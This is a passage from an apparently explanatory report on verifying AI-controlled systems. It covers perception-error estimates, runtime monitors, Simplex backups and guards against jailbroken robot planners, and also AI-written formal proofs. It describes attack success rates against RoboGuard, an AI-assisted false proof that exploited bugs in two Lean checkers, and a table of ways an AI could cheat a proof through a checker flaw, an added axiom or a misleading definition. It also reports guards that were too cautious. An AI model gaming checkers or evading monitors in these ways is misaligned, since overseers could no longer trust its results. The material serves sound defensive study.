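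For a plane that starts on the line and heads straight, multiplying out the published probabilities gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps and about 8% within ten. The chance of turning too far is 1.7% within three steps and about 10% within ten. No airport would accept those figures, but Boeing can use them to judge how much the network's errors matter to the plane, which it can't judge from the network's 62% accuracy.

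Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that uses the network's internal activity to reject images the network is likely to get wrong. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after repeated failures it stops. About 82% of the images pass. The same calculation with the error rates for those images gives a 0.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps and a 0.8% chance of turning too far, less than half the earlier figures.

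None of these numbers is a proven upper bound. They are estimates that depend on several assumptions about the images:

- The images are a fair sample of what the camera will see, and conditions don't change. If the sample contains no snow, the result doesn't apply to snow.
- Each error is independent of the one before, given the plane's position. In reality a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably be there in the next, so mistakes may come in runs and carry the plane further off course.
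- A mistake that never occurred in the sample has probability zero. TaxiNet never placed the plane on the left when it was far to the right, but there were only 629 such images. A true error rate of nearly 0.5% would be compatible with that record.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the whole system to account for sampling error. The computation was so slow that they could not go beyond three steps in two hours. They also left out mistakes that never occurred in the sample.

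*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of the weather problem by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. It builds a separate table for each and analyses 20-step scenarios in either light, including ones where the light changes. People have to anticipate each new condition and collect images for it. Simulators can help find these conditions. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues generated runway scenarios for a flight simulator, found cases in which the system failed, and retrained the network to remove several of them.

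A sound abstraction, which would list every estimate the network could return for each position, would give a stronger result than a table of frequencies. But *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) acknowledges that this shifts the problem to proving that the list is complete. Nobody knows how to prove that for an outdoor camera.

The interface should at least state the assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a perception network a contract that states the conditions under which it is reliable, such as the lighting and sensor quality. The network would attach a measure of uncertainty to each answer, such as "pedestrian", and would answer "unknown" when the conditions don't hold, so that a simpler controller can take over.

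### Training a network to provide the proof

Some systems measure their state directly instead of using a camera, such as a drone that measures its position, speed and tilt. If a neural network steers the drone, engineers want to know that it always brings the drone back to its target. They can show this with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. As V shrinks, the drone has to approach its target, just as a marble in a bowl has to approach the bottom if its height keeps falling.

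Suppose a controller halves the drone's distance d from the target every second. Then V = d² falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the drone closes in on the target. This decrease also proves safety, because a drone that starts where V is below 4 can never reach a place where V is above 4.

For a neural controller, nobody can find V by such simple algebra, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. This *learned certificate* can come from any training method, even an unreliable one, because the verifier then checks whether the conditions hold for every state in a region.

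The 2026 competition included two sets of learned certificates. The first has 80 problems about a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. In each, the tool must determine whether V decreases everywhere in a ring-shaped region around the target. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12, and no other tool settled more than nine. The second set has 12 problems from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, and half of the certificates were wrong.

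Six variables is far fewer than the 216,000 numbers in one TaxiNet image, and the networks in these problems have at most about 4,000 parameters. The drone's physics is also simplified. Its designers trained a small network to imitate the equations of motion so that the verifier would not have to handle sines and cosines. The proof covers only that imitation, so a real drone could behave differently.

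### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose running only proved code. The network itself doesn't need to be verified, because it is used only to find the algorithm. The step from network to code is called *distillation*. If the task has a specification, the code only has to meet it and doesn't have to behave exactly like the network.

The taxiing controller with the image generator provides a small example of part of this. Ali ArjomandBigdeli and Stanley Bak, who contributed those problems to the competition, had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of inputs. The verifier's task was to show that the network stays close to its formula:

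Ax + b + l ≤ network(x) ≤ Ax + b + u, for every x in the region

Here A and b define the formula, and l and u are the margins of error. The network has 203,000 parameters, while each formula needs only a few numbers. The tools proved 59 of the 60 problems and found a counterexample to the other. Where the inequality holds, engineers can use the formula in a proof about the plane and add the margins, or use the formula instead of the network to steer the plane.

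This works because the controller has four inputs and a simple task. Code that reproduced all the judgements of a network that recognises pedestrians might be as long and obscure as the network's parameters, and there would still be no specification of a pedestrian to check it against. Distillation is therefore most promising for tasks that people can already specify, such as sorting data or steering towards a known point, and least helpful for vision and language, where engineers have the fewest alternatives to a neural network.

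## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

When engineers can neither verify a neural network nor replace it with code, they can use it if a simpler controller is ready to take over. They have to prove that the takeover always comes early enough, but they don't have to prove anything about the network. They also need a way to detect when the model used in the proof no longer matches the world.

### The Simplex design

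The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an *advanced controller* (here the AI), a backup controller that is simple enough to verify, and a *decision module* that chooses which of them controls the machine at each step.

Like the verifier for a car, the decision module has to look further ahead than the next state because physical systems have inertia (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*).

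*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety requirement, and *recoverable* if the backup controller can also keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 10 metres away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The decision module lets the AI act only if the system will still be recoverable afterwards. So a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe whatever the AI does, provided the model of the system is right.

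### A valve that closes late

In the original tank example, closing the valve stopped the inflow at once. Suppose the valve now takes a minute to close, during which water keeps flowing in at the old rate. The drain still removes between 2 and 5 units a minute.

At a level of 95, the old rule allowed an inflow of 7 because the level could reach at most 100 by the end of the minute. If the decision module then closes the valve, another 7 units flow in while the drain may remove only 2. The total can reach 105, so up to 5 units can spill.

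The new rule has to count both minutes. For a level h and an inflow u of at least 2, it is:

h + 2 × (u − 2) ≤ 100

At a level of 95, the largest whole number that satisfies this is 4, because 95 + 2 × (4 − 2) = 99. The slow valve therefore reduces the AI's choices from eight inflows to five.

Whether a state is recoverable now depends on the valve as well as the water level. If the level is 97 and 4 units a minute are flowing in, the backup can still close the valve in time, and the level peaks at 99. If 7 units a minute are flowing in at the same starting level, the water could reach 102.

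### Shields and stored plans

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A *shield* keeps the agent in control but removes unsafe actions from its choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment. At a level of 95, a shield would offer the agent inflows from 0 to 4. A Simplex decision module would instead wait for the agent's request and hand the valve to the backup if the agent asked for 5. Some shields also act after the agent has chosen, replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls these "post-posed" shields.

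Adding the shield before training rather than after changes what the agent learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield learned to perform nearly as well as the shield's limits allow. Agents trained without one may learn an unsafe strategy, which a shield added later keeps interrupting. But an agent that always trains with a shield may come to rely on it.

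The original Simplex design needs a verified backup controller, which can be hard to build. Mehmood and colleagues' *black-box* variant removes this requirement. At each step, an unverified second controller proposes a short sequence of commands that begins with the AI's command. The decision module checks the whole sequence against the model and stores it if it is safe. For the tank, a sequence might be "let in 4 units a minute, then close the valve and keep it closed". If the next proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the decision module carries out the rest of the stored sequence.

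The stored sequence can be short, but it must end in a condition that stays safe indefinitely, such as a car being parked or aircraft flying away from each other. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. Ammann suggests using this design for guaranteed safe AI because the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

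Mehmood and colleagues tested the black-box design on simulated F-16 fighter jets, using neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. When the black-box design was added with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The decision module used the same flight model as the simulation, so these tests provide little evidence of how the design would perform if its model were wrong.

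### Comparing predictions with observations

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates the gap between a model and the world with a proof about a bouncing ball, which doesn't make any car safer if its file is renamed "car".

ModelPlex uses a model's safety proof to generate two kinds of runtime check. One checks that the model permits each command, and the other checks that it permits the measured result. For example, a model of a bouncing ball may assume that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball fails the checks. ModelPlex also proves that the safety proof applies to the real system as long as the checks pass.

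A monitor could check the tank's level every minute. If the level is 95 and the inflow is 4, the model predicts a level between 94 and 97 a minute later. A reading of 99 would mean that nothing had drained.

A monitor may detect a failure of the model too late to prevent harm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but can detect a model failure only from its physical effects. If the drain blocks just after the decision module accepts an inflow of 4, the level reaches 99 before the monitor raises an alarm. Another 4 units flow in while the valve closes, and 3 units spill.

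To guard against a sudden blockage, the engineers would have to limit the inflow to 2. They would get the same limit by assuming that the drain might always be blocked, so checking the level once a minute gains them nothing here. A flow meter that detected the blockage immediately would let them raise the limit to 3, because only the minute in which the valve closes would pass without drainage.

Measurement errors make detection slower. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by 1 unit in either direction, and the inflow is 4. With a healthy drain, the level can rise by 2 units in a minute, which the sensor could show as 4. With a blocked drain, the level actually rises by 4. An alarm threshold of 4 would sometimes cause false alarms, and any higher threshold could miss a complete blockage. The monitor can always tell the two cases apart only after three minutes, when the measured rise is at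 most 8 with a healthy drain and at least 10 with a blocked one.

Rare false alarms add up. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will average almost one false alarm a day. That rate is acceptable for a tank but not for a lorry that brakes hard on a motorway each time. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes the extreme case, in which a monitor that lets nothing pass makes a neural network safe but useless.

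Some failures never show up in the sensor readings. If the level sensor sticks at 95, its reading stays within the range predicted for an inflow of 4, even while the tank overflows. An independent second sensor would reveal this, but Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties can't be monitored at all, because they depend on hidden physical quantities or future behaviour. A monitor can also check for the wrong kind of failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulations that safety checks on the vehicle alone didn't catch faulty commands from its mission planner.

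### Evidence from aircraft and cars

The best evidence from real use comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from the human pilot when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its backup controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. False alarms matter too, since an unexpected climb could be dangerous in combat, and Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary among the system's requirements. Because the ground doesn't move, Auto GCAS has an easier task than a backup driver on a busy road.

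A simple backup may also be too weak. *Race to Recovery* (2026) compared two controllers for regaining control of a skidding car, one that had learned from autonomous racing and one that cautiously followed a path. In 179 valid runs with a real vehicle, the racing controller did better in the skids where the path-following controller failed. Such a learned controller is hard to verify in advance, but the black-box design could use it because the decision module checks each plan.

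### Checking robot plans written by language models

A language model can plan a robot's actions, but a malicious user may trick it into planning something dangerous. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard called RoboGuard to prevent this. Engineers give it general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas such as:

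G ¬goto(region_2)

This means "never go to region 2". An ordinary program then checks every step of the plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the strongest attack prepared without access to the guard from 92.3% to 2.3%. Attackers who could see the guard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The robot still completed all its harmless tasks.

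Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. For instance, the second model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, an attacker told the robot to hit a person who wasn't yet on its map. RoboGuard let the robot explore and wrote a rule to protect the person only after the robot's mapping software had found them, so it couldn't have protected someone the software missed.

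RoboGuard did much worse in a test by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. They gave several systems 230 commands for robots, including everyday requests with missing information:

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |
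| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% |

SafeGate uses a language model to list a command's hazards and any missing information, then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or prompt the user for clarification. A request to bring someone a bottle breaks none of RoboGuard's rules, but SafeGate can prompt the user to specify what is in the bottle.

Obi and colleagues also wrote the benchmark, which may favour their system. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. RoboGuard, SELP and SafeGate all used GPT-4o, so they might do better with newer models.

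Guards can also be too cautious for long tasks, where wrongly blocking a single step can ruin the whole task. In tests reported in *RoboSafe* (2025), the average score of one over-sensitive guard fell to 6%.

It is also hard to check whether the robot has done what the plan required. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of thirteen AI systems that judge from images whether a robot's manipulation succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

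### Does a monitor admit that there is no guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds objected that a guarantee makes monitoring pointless. The reply was that the guarantee depends on a condition, which the monitor checks. Aircraft engineers can likewise trust their calculations about a wing and still inspect it for cracks. ModelPlex makes this reply precise by proving that the system is safe as long as the checks pass.

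The reply works only if the monitor can detect a failed condition in time. It doesn't help with the stuck sensor, or with a drain that blocks when the tank is nearly full. In such cases Hatfield-Dodds is right that the word "guarantee" is too strong.

An alarm means that the model is wrong, but engineers may have used the same model to prove that the backup can recover, in which case the proof may not hold. For example, closing a tank's inlet valve still prevents an overflow if the drain is blocked, but not if heavy rain is filling the tank. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings, and it only has to meet a smaller set of core safety requirements. Its proof can therefore still hold in some cases where the main model is wrong.

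The backup and the decision module also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design doesn't protect against an operating-system fault that crashes either of them.

### When there is no safe state to fall back on

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. A backup controller has to bring the car to a safe state first. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that a group of fast aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. The aircraft can circle only until they run out of fuel.

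The tank has the same problem if a building's sprinklers need at least 20 units of water. Closing the valve at a level of 95 prevents an overflow, but the drain could then lower the level to 20 in as little as 15 minutes. A permanent backup would have to keep adjusting the inflow, which is a simpler version of the AI's job.

Sometimes engineers have to accept a backup that they haven't fully verified. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, brakes if it can't find a plan that passes its checks. The braking doesn't have to pass those checks, even though a sudden stop in fast traffic can cause a crash.

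Running an AI only for limited periods, as Ammann suggests, also requires a fallback for when a period ends. An electricity grid can't pause until a new proof is ready, so its fallback would have to be another controller that can run the grid. The AI would always have to leave that controller enough spare generating capacity to take over, even when using that capacity would be cheaper.

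## Producing proofs with AI and checking them

Producing new proofs faster shortens the time an operator must rely on a fallback. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days in 2026 to prove the theorem. That proof is too long for anyone to read, but it can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it.

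### Why nobody has to trust the AI

Testing whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn finds a factor only on the 23rd attempt. But if someone supplies the factors 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that 8,051 is not prime, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a liar or a lucky guess.

Formal proofs work the same way. Finding a proof can involve thousands of dead ends and may require insight. The proof checker examines only the finished proof and confirms that each step follows by a fixed rule. In Lean, the language most of the projects below use, users and AI systems write commands called *tactics*, which search for the steps and assemble the proof. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the checker, including AI-written code, "untrusted search". If an AI's confused or dishonest reasoning produces an invalid proof, a sound checker rejects it. Lean's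 *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that users can export a proof and recheck it with a different program on another machine.

Lean's developers call their checker the kernel. It has nothing to do with an operating-system kernel such as seL4.

### Where guarantees begin

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Under their definition, a converging estimate, a sound bound or a proof counts as a guarantee, but tests alone do not.

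Suppose the true chance that a tank overflows this year is 0.3%. A converging estimate might be 0.1% today and reach 0.3% only after another month of computing. A sound upper bound might be as high as 1%, but it can't be lower than 0.3%. An operator who has to decide today can rely only on a sound bound or a proof, so in practice only these count as guarantees. Both have taken a lot of work to produce, and AI that writes proofs with little effort would make them practical for far more systems.

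### The halting problem

A common objection is that computer science has already ruled this out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. A later theorem extends this limit to almost any question about what a program does, including whether it is safe.

A verifier can reject any program it has no proof for, so it doesn't have to determine whether every possible program meets its specification. Engineers can write their programs so that a proof exists.

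The Collatz conjecture, for example, is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this takes eight steps. The conjecture is that the procedure reaches 1 from any starting number, and extensive testing has found no exception, as Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. But testing can't prove the conjecture, so a verifier without a proof has to reject any program whose safety depends on it.

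An engineer can get around this by adding a counter that stops the procedure after 1,000 steps. Proving that the procedure stops is then trivial, because the counter falls by one at each step and can't go below zero. The verified PocketFlow loop also has a step limit.

Turing's theorem still means that any sound verifier will reject some safe programs. How much this matters in practice depends on how often ordinary programs, written without proofs in mind, can be proved safe.

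### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published a large test of that question. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that takes a block of data and passes it to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The property, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry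 Points* (2026) describes it, is roughly:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them.

Starting from existing tests avoids part of the specification problem, because programmers had already decided what to check and a crash counts as a failure in any library. But the absence of crashes is a weak property, since a library that gave the wrong answer to every request could still satisfy it. The proofs also cover only the code that the 239 entry points reach.

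Sources differ on how many lines of proof were written. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give about 180 million, written for Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. The lower figure fits the other numbers much better. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction, and 239 programs of that size would need about 143 million lines.

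Along the way, Claude found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out concurrent programs, code that a program loads while running, and hardware faults. Most servers and PCs use other processors, such as x86 chips, for which the library compiles to different instructions, so the proofs don't cover the copies most people run. The bug fixes still help all the library's users, because they change the source code.

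Other researchers have begun to work on the more complicated x86 chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

### Proving more than the absence of crashes

The lean-zip project proved a stronger property of a smaller program. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean, passed the test suite and then proved that compressing data and decompressing it again returns the original. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the slides of a talk by the language's creator, gives the theorem, which in ordinary notation is:

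decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for all data under 1 GiB and every level

The level controls how much work the program does to make the file smaller. A library that never crashes could still corrupt files, and this theorem rules that out for any file below the size limit.

The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the equation. It also doesn't require that other zlib programs can read the output, so the test suite still matters. Anthropic and Theorem's study addressed compatibility for a different version of zlib, the one in the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that Claude proved this version follows the published description of the format.

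In the same study, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. Claude also proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. A proof can't establish that the description is right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

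Security properties can be much harder to state. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties including *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. A person guides the AI agent that writes the specifications. Other agents then look for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker verifies it against the approved specification.

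The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), reports only that the total is over three million. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. A mistake in those lines could make the theorem worthless, whereas the checker would reject the proof if the agents had made a mistake in writing it.

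### A false proof that two checkers accepted

All of this depends on the proof checker being right. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean's checker accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. De Moura (2026) explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

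Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a folder might consist of a name and a list of folders. Such a definition is *nested*, because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The checker replaces the list with a helper type that it generates. Some types have parameters that don't appear in any of their parts. The checker dropped these parameters when it generated the helper type, so it never checked them. An attacker could put a meaningless expression in such a parameter and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

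The part of Lean that people normally use checks these parameters and would have caught the problem. The false proof used *metaprogramming*, code that generates other code, to bypass it and send the definition directly to the checker.

Nanoda did check the dropped parameters, but it had an unrelated bug that made it fail to check a type's name in one kind of expression. The false proof contained an expression that exploited this bug, in the one place that Lean's checker didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug about a week earlier, but the version that accepted the proof predated the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

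On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. An OpenAI cybersecurity model then helped them find more mistakes in the checker, which they also fixed.

Paulson, known for his work on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some reason to disagree, because nanoda caught all the additional mistakes. But nobody had used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so they don't contradict Paulson's remark about real cases.

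A second checker protects less against an AI than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because the AI searches for a proof that passes rather than submitting proofs at random. It needs only one flaw in each checker and a way to combine them, as in Kumar's disproof.

### How Lean's developers responded

Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass it by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the checker has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from. Moon and Varshney's proof about agents uses the same reasoning.

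The developers added tests based on the exploit, and their public site for checking submitted proofs now runs an up-to-date version of nanoda by default. By October they had also added a command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox, optionally with four additional checkers, as De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The checker takes only about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

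The reasoning here is somewhat circular, because the official Lean checker verified the proof about con-leche. A bug in that checker could in principle have meant that it accepted a faulty proof. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Con-leche removes programming mistakes like the one that caused the July bug, provided no similar mistake affected its own proof.

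### Three ways to "prove" that 1 is prime

A checked proof can mislead for reasons other than a faulty checker. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask about an AI-written proof: whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second checker also accepts the proof.

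Suppose an AI has to prove a false statement, that 1 is a prime number. It could cheat in three ways:

| Fault | How the AI cheats | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty checker | It finds an invalid proof that the checker wrongly accepts | Run a second checker that doesn't have the same fault |
| Added axiom | It declares "1 is prime" to be an axiom | Ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem |
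| Misleading definition | It changes what "prime" means | Read the definition |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to spot in a proof's list of axioms.

The third kind of cheating is harder to notice. The AI might write this definition:

IsPrime(n) means that every number that divides n is either 1 or n

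A formal definition might call n prime if its only divisors are 1 and n. This looks like the definition many people learned at school, and it gives the right answer for 7 and 9. But it also makes 1 prime, because the only divisor of 1 is 1. The definition should require n to be greater than 1. Without that requirement, a proof that 1 is prime is correct and needs no extra axioms. Any proof checker will accept it, because checkers test whether a proof follows from the definition and cannot test whether the definition matches what mathematicians mean by "prime".

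Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny Lean files to demonstrate such tricks. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one states that 1 is prime. Three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, including nanoda. The list of axioms exposed two other files, and rechecking exposed one that had skipped the checker.

Honest authors make the same kinds of mistake. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean.

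The Xena Project looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed that the main theorem was proved.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. This matters to mathematicians who want to know whether the written argument works, but it matters less for safety, where any valid proof of the theorem will do. Safety still requires that the formal statement of the theorem say what was intended, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary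 mathematical language.

### What people still have to read

As proofs get easier to produce, people spend more of their effort on the statements to be proved. Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Even specialists get these wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

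Keles thinks the volume of proofs makes this worse. When a proof took years, people had every reason to choose a property worth proving, and other experts examined the result closely. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for experts to examine that closely. He suggests that people stop using the phrase and always state which properties of which program have been proved, and what the proof assumes.

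Separating the proof from the statement makes review possible. At 200 lines an hour, reading the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof would take one person about 16 years. Reading the 26,000 trusted lines would take 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work, which a small team could manage.

The trusted part isn't always that small. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project reports not having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all of them.

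Reviewers can protect themselves by settling the theorem statement before the AI starts work. With Lean's comparator tool, which is designed for this, a person puts the theorem in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and the AI puts its proof in another. The tool then checks that the AI proved that exact theorem from those axioms. Comparator doesn't help if the checker itself is faulty. According to Lean's notes on the July fix (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even with comparator.

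Rechecking a proof can also require a powerful computer. When Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He ran the code in a sandbox because compiling AI-written Lean code can also run other commands, such as ones that delete files. Outsiders who can't afford such a machine have to trust someone else's report that the proof compiles.

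Reviewers can check the definitions by asking for small extra theorems, much as engineers ask the owner of a tank about particular cases. With the faulty definition of a prime, an AI could prove that 7 is prime and that 9 is not, but it could never prove that 1 is not prime. This failure would lead the reviewer to re-examine the definition.

The Xena Project points out that the best evidence for Axiom's definitions is that the proof succeeded. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the theorem would probably be false and have no proof. Safety theorems don't have this protection. If a definition of "spill" leaves out some spills, the theorem "the tank never spills" becomes easier to prove, so a proof found quickly may be a reason to reread the definition.

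## Compilers, hardware and devices that the proof takes for granted

Even if the engineers have defined a spill correctly and the proof checker has no faults, their theorem is only about the program. The valve responds to an electrical signal, and its movement also depends on the compiler, operating system, processor and motor. A software proof usually assumes that all four work correctly.

### The layers beneath a verified program

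The tank's guard depends on at least seven layers:

| Layer | Usual assumption | How the guard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input parser | It turns any message into a valid value and does nothing else | A malformed message overwrites the guard's memory |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code | A comparison with the limit gives the wrong answer |
| Language runtime (support code that a running program needs) | Memory never runs out, and library functions do what their documentation describes | The guard crashes with the valve open |
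| Operating system | It runs the guard on time and keeps other programs away from its data | Another program changes the limit |
| Processor | It carries out every instruction as the manual describes | A flaw gives an attacker control of the machine |
| Memory | A stored value stays the same until a program changes it | The limit of 100 becomes 228 |
| Sensors and actuators | Readings match the water level, and the valve obeys commands | The sensor sticks, or the valve jams open |

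Researchers have removed some of these layers from the trusted base. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that seL4's proofs extend to the machine code, and that the C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning.

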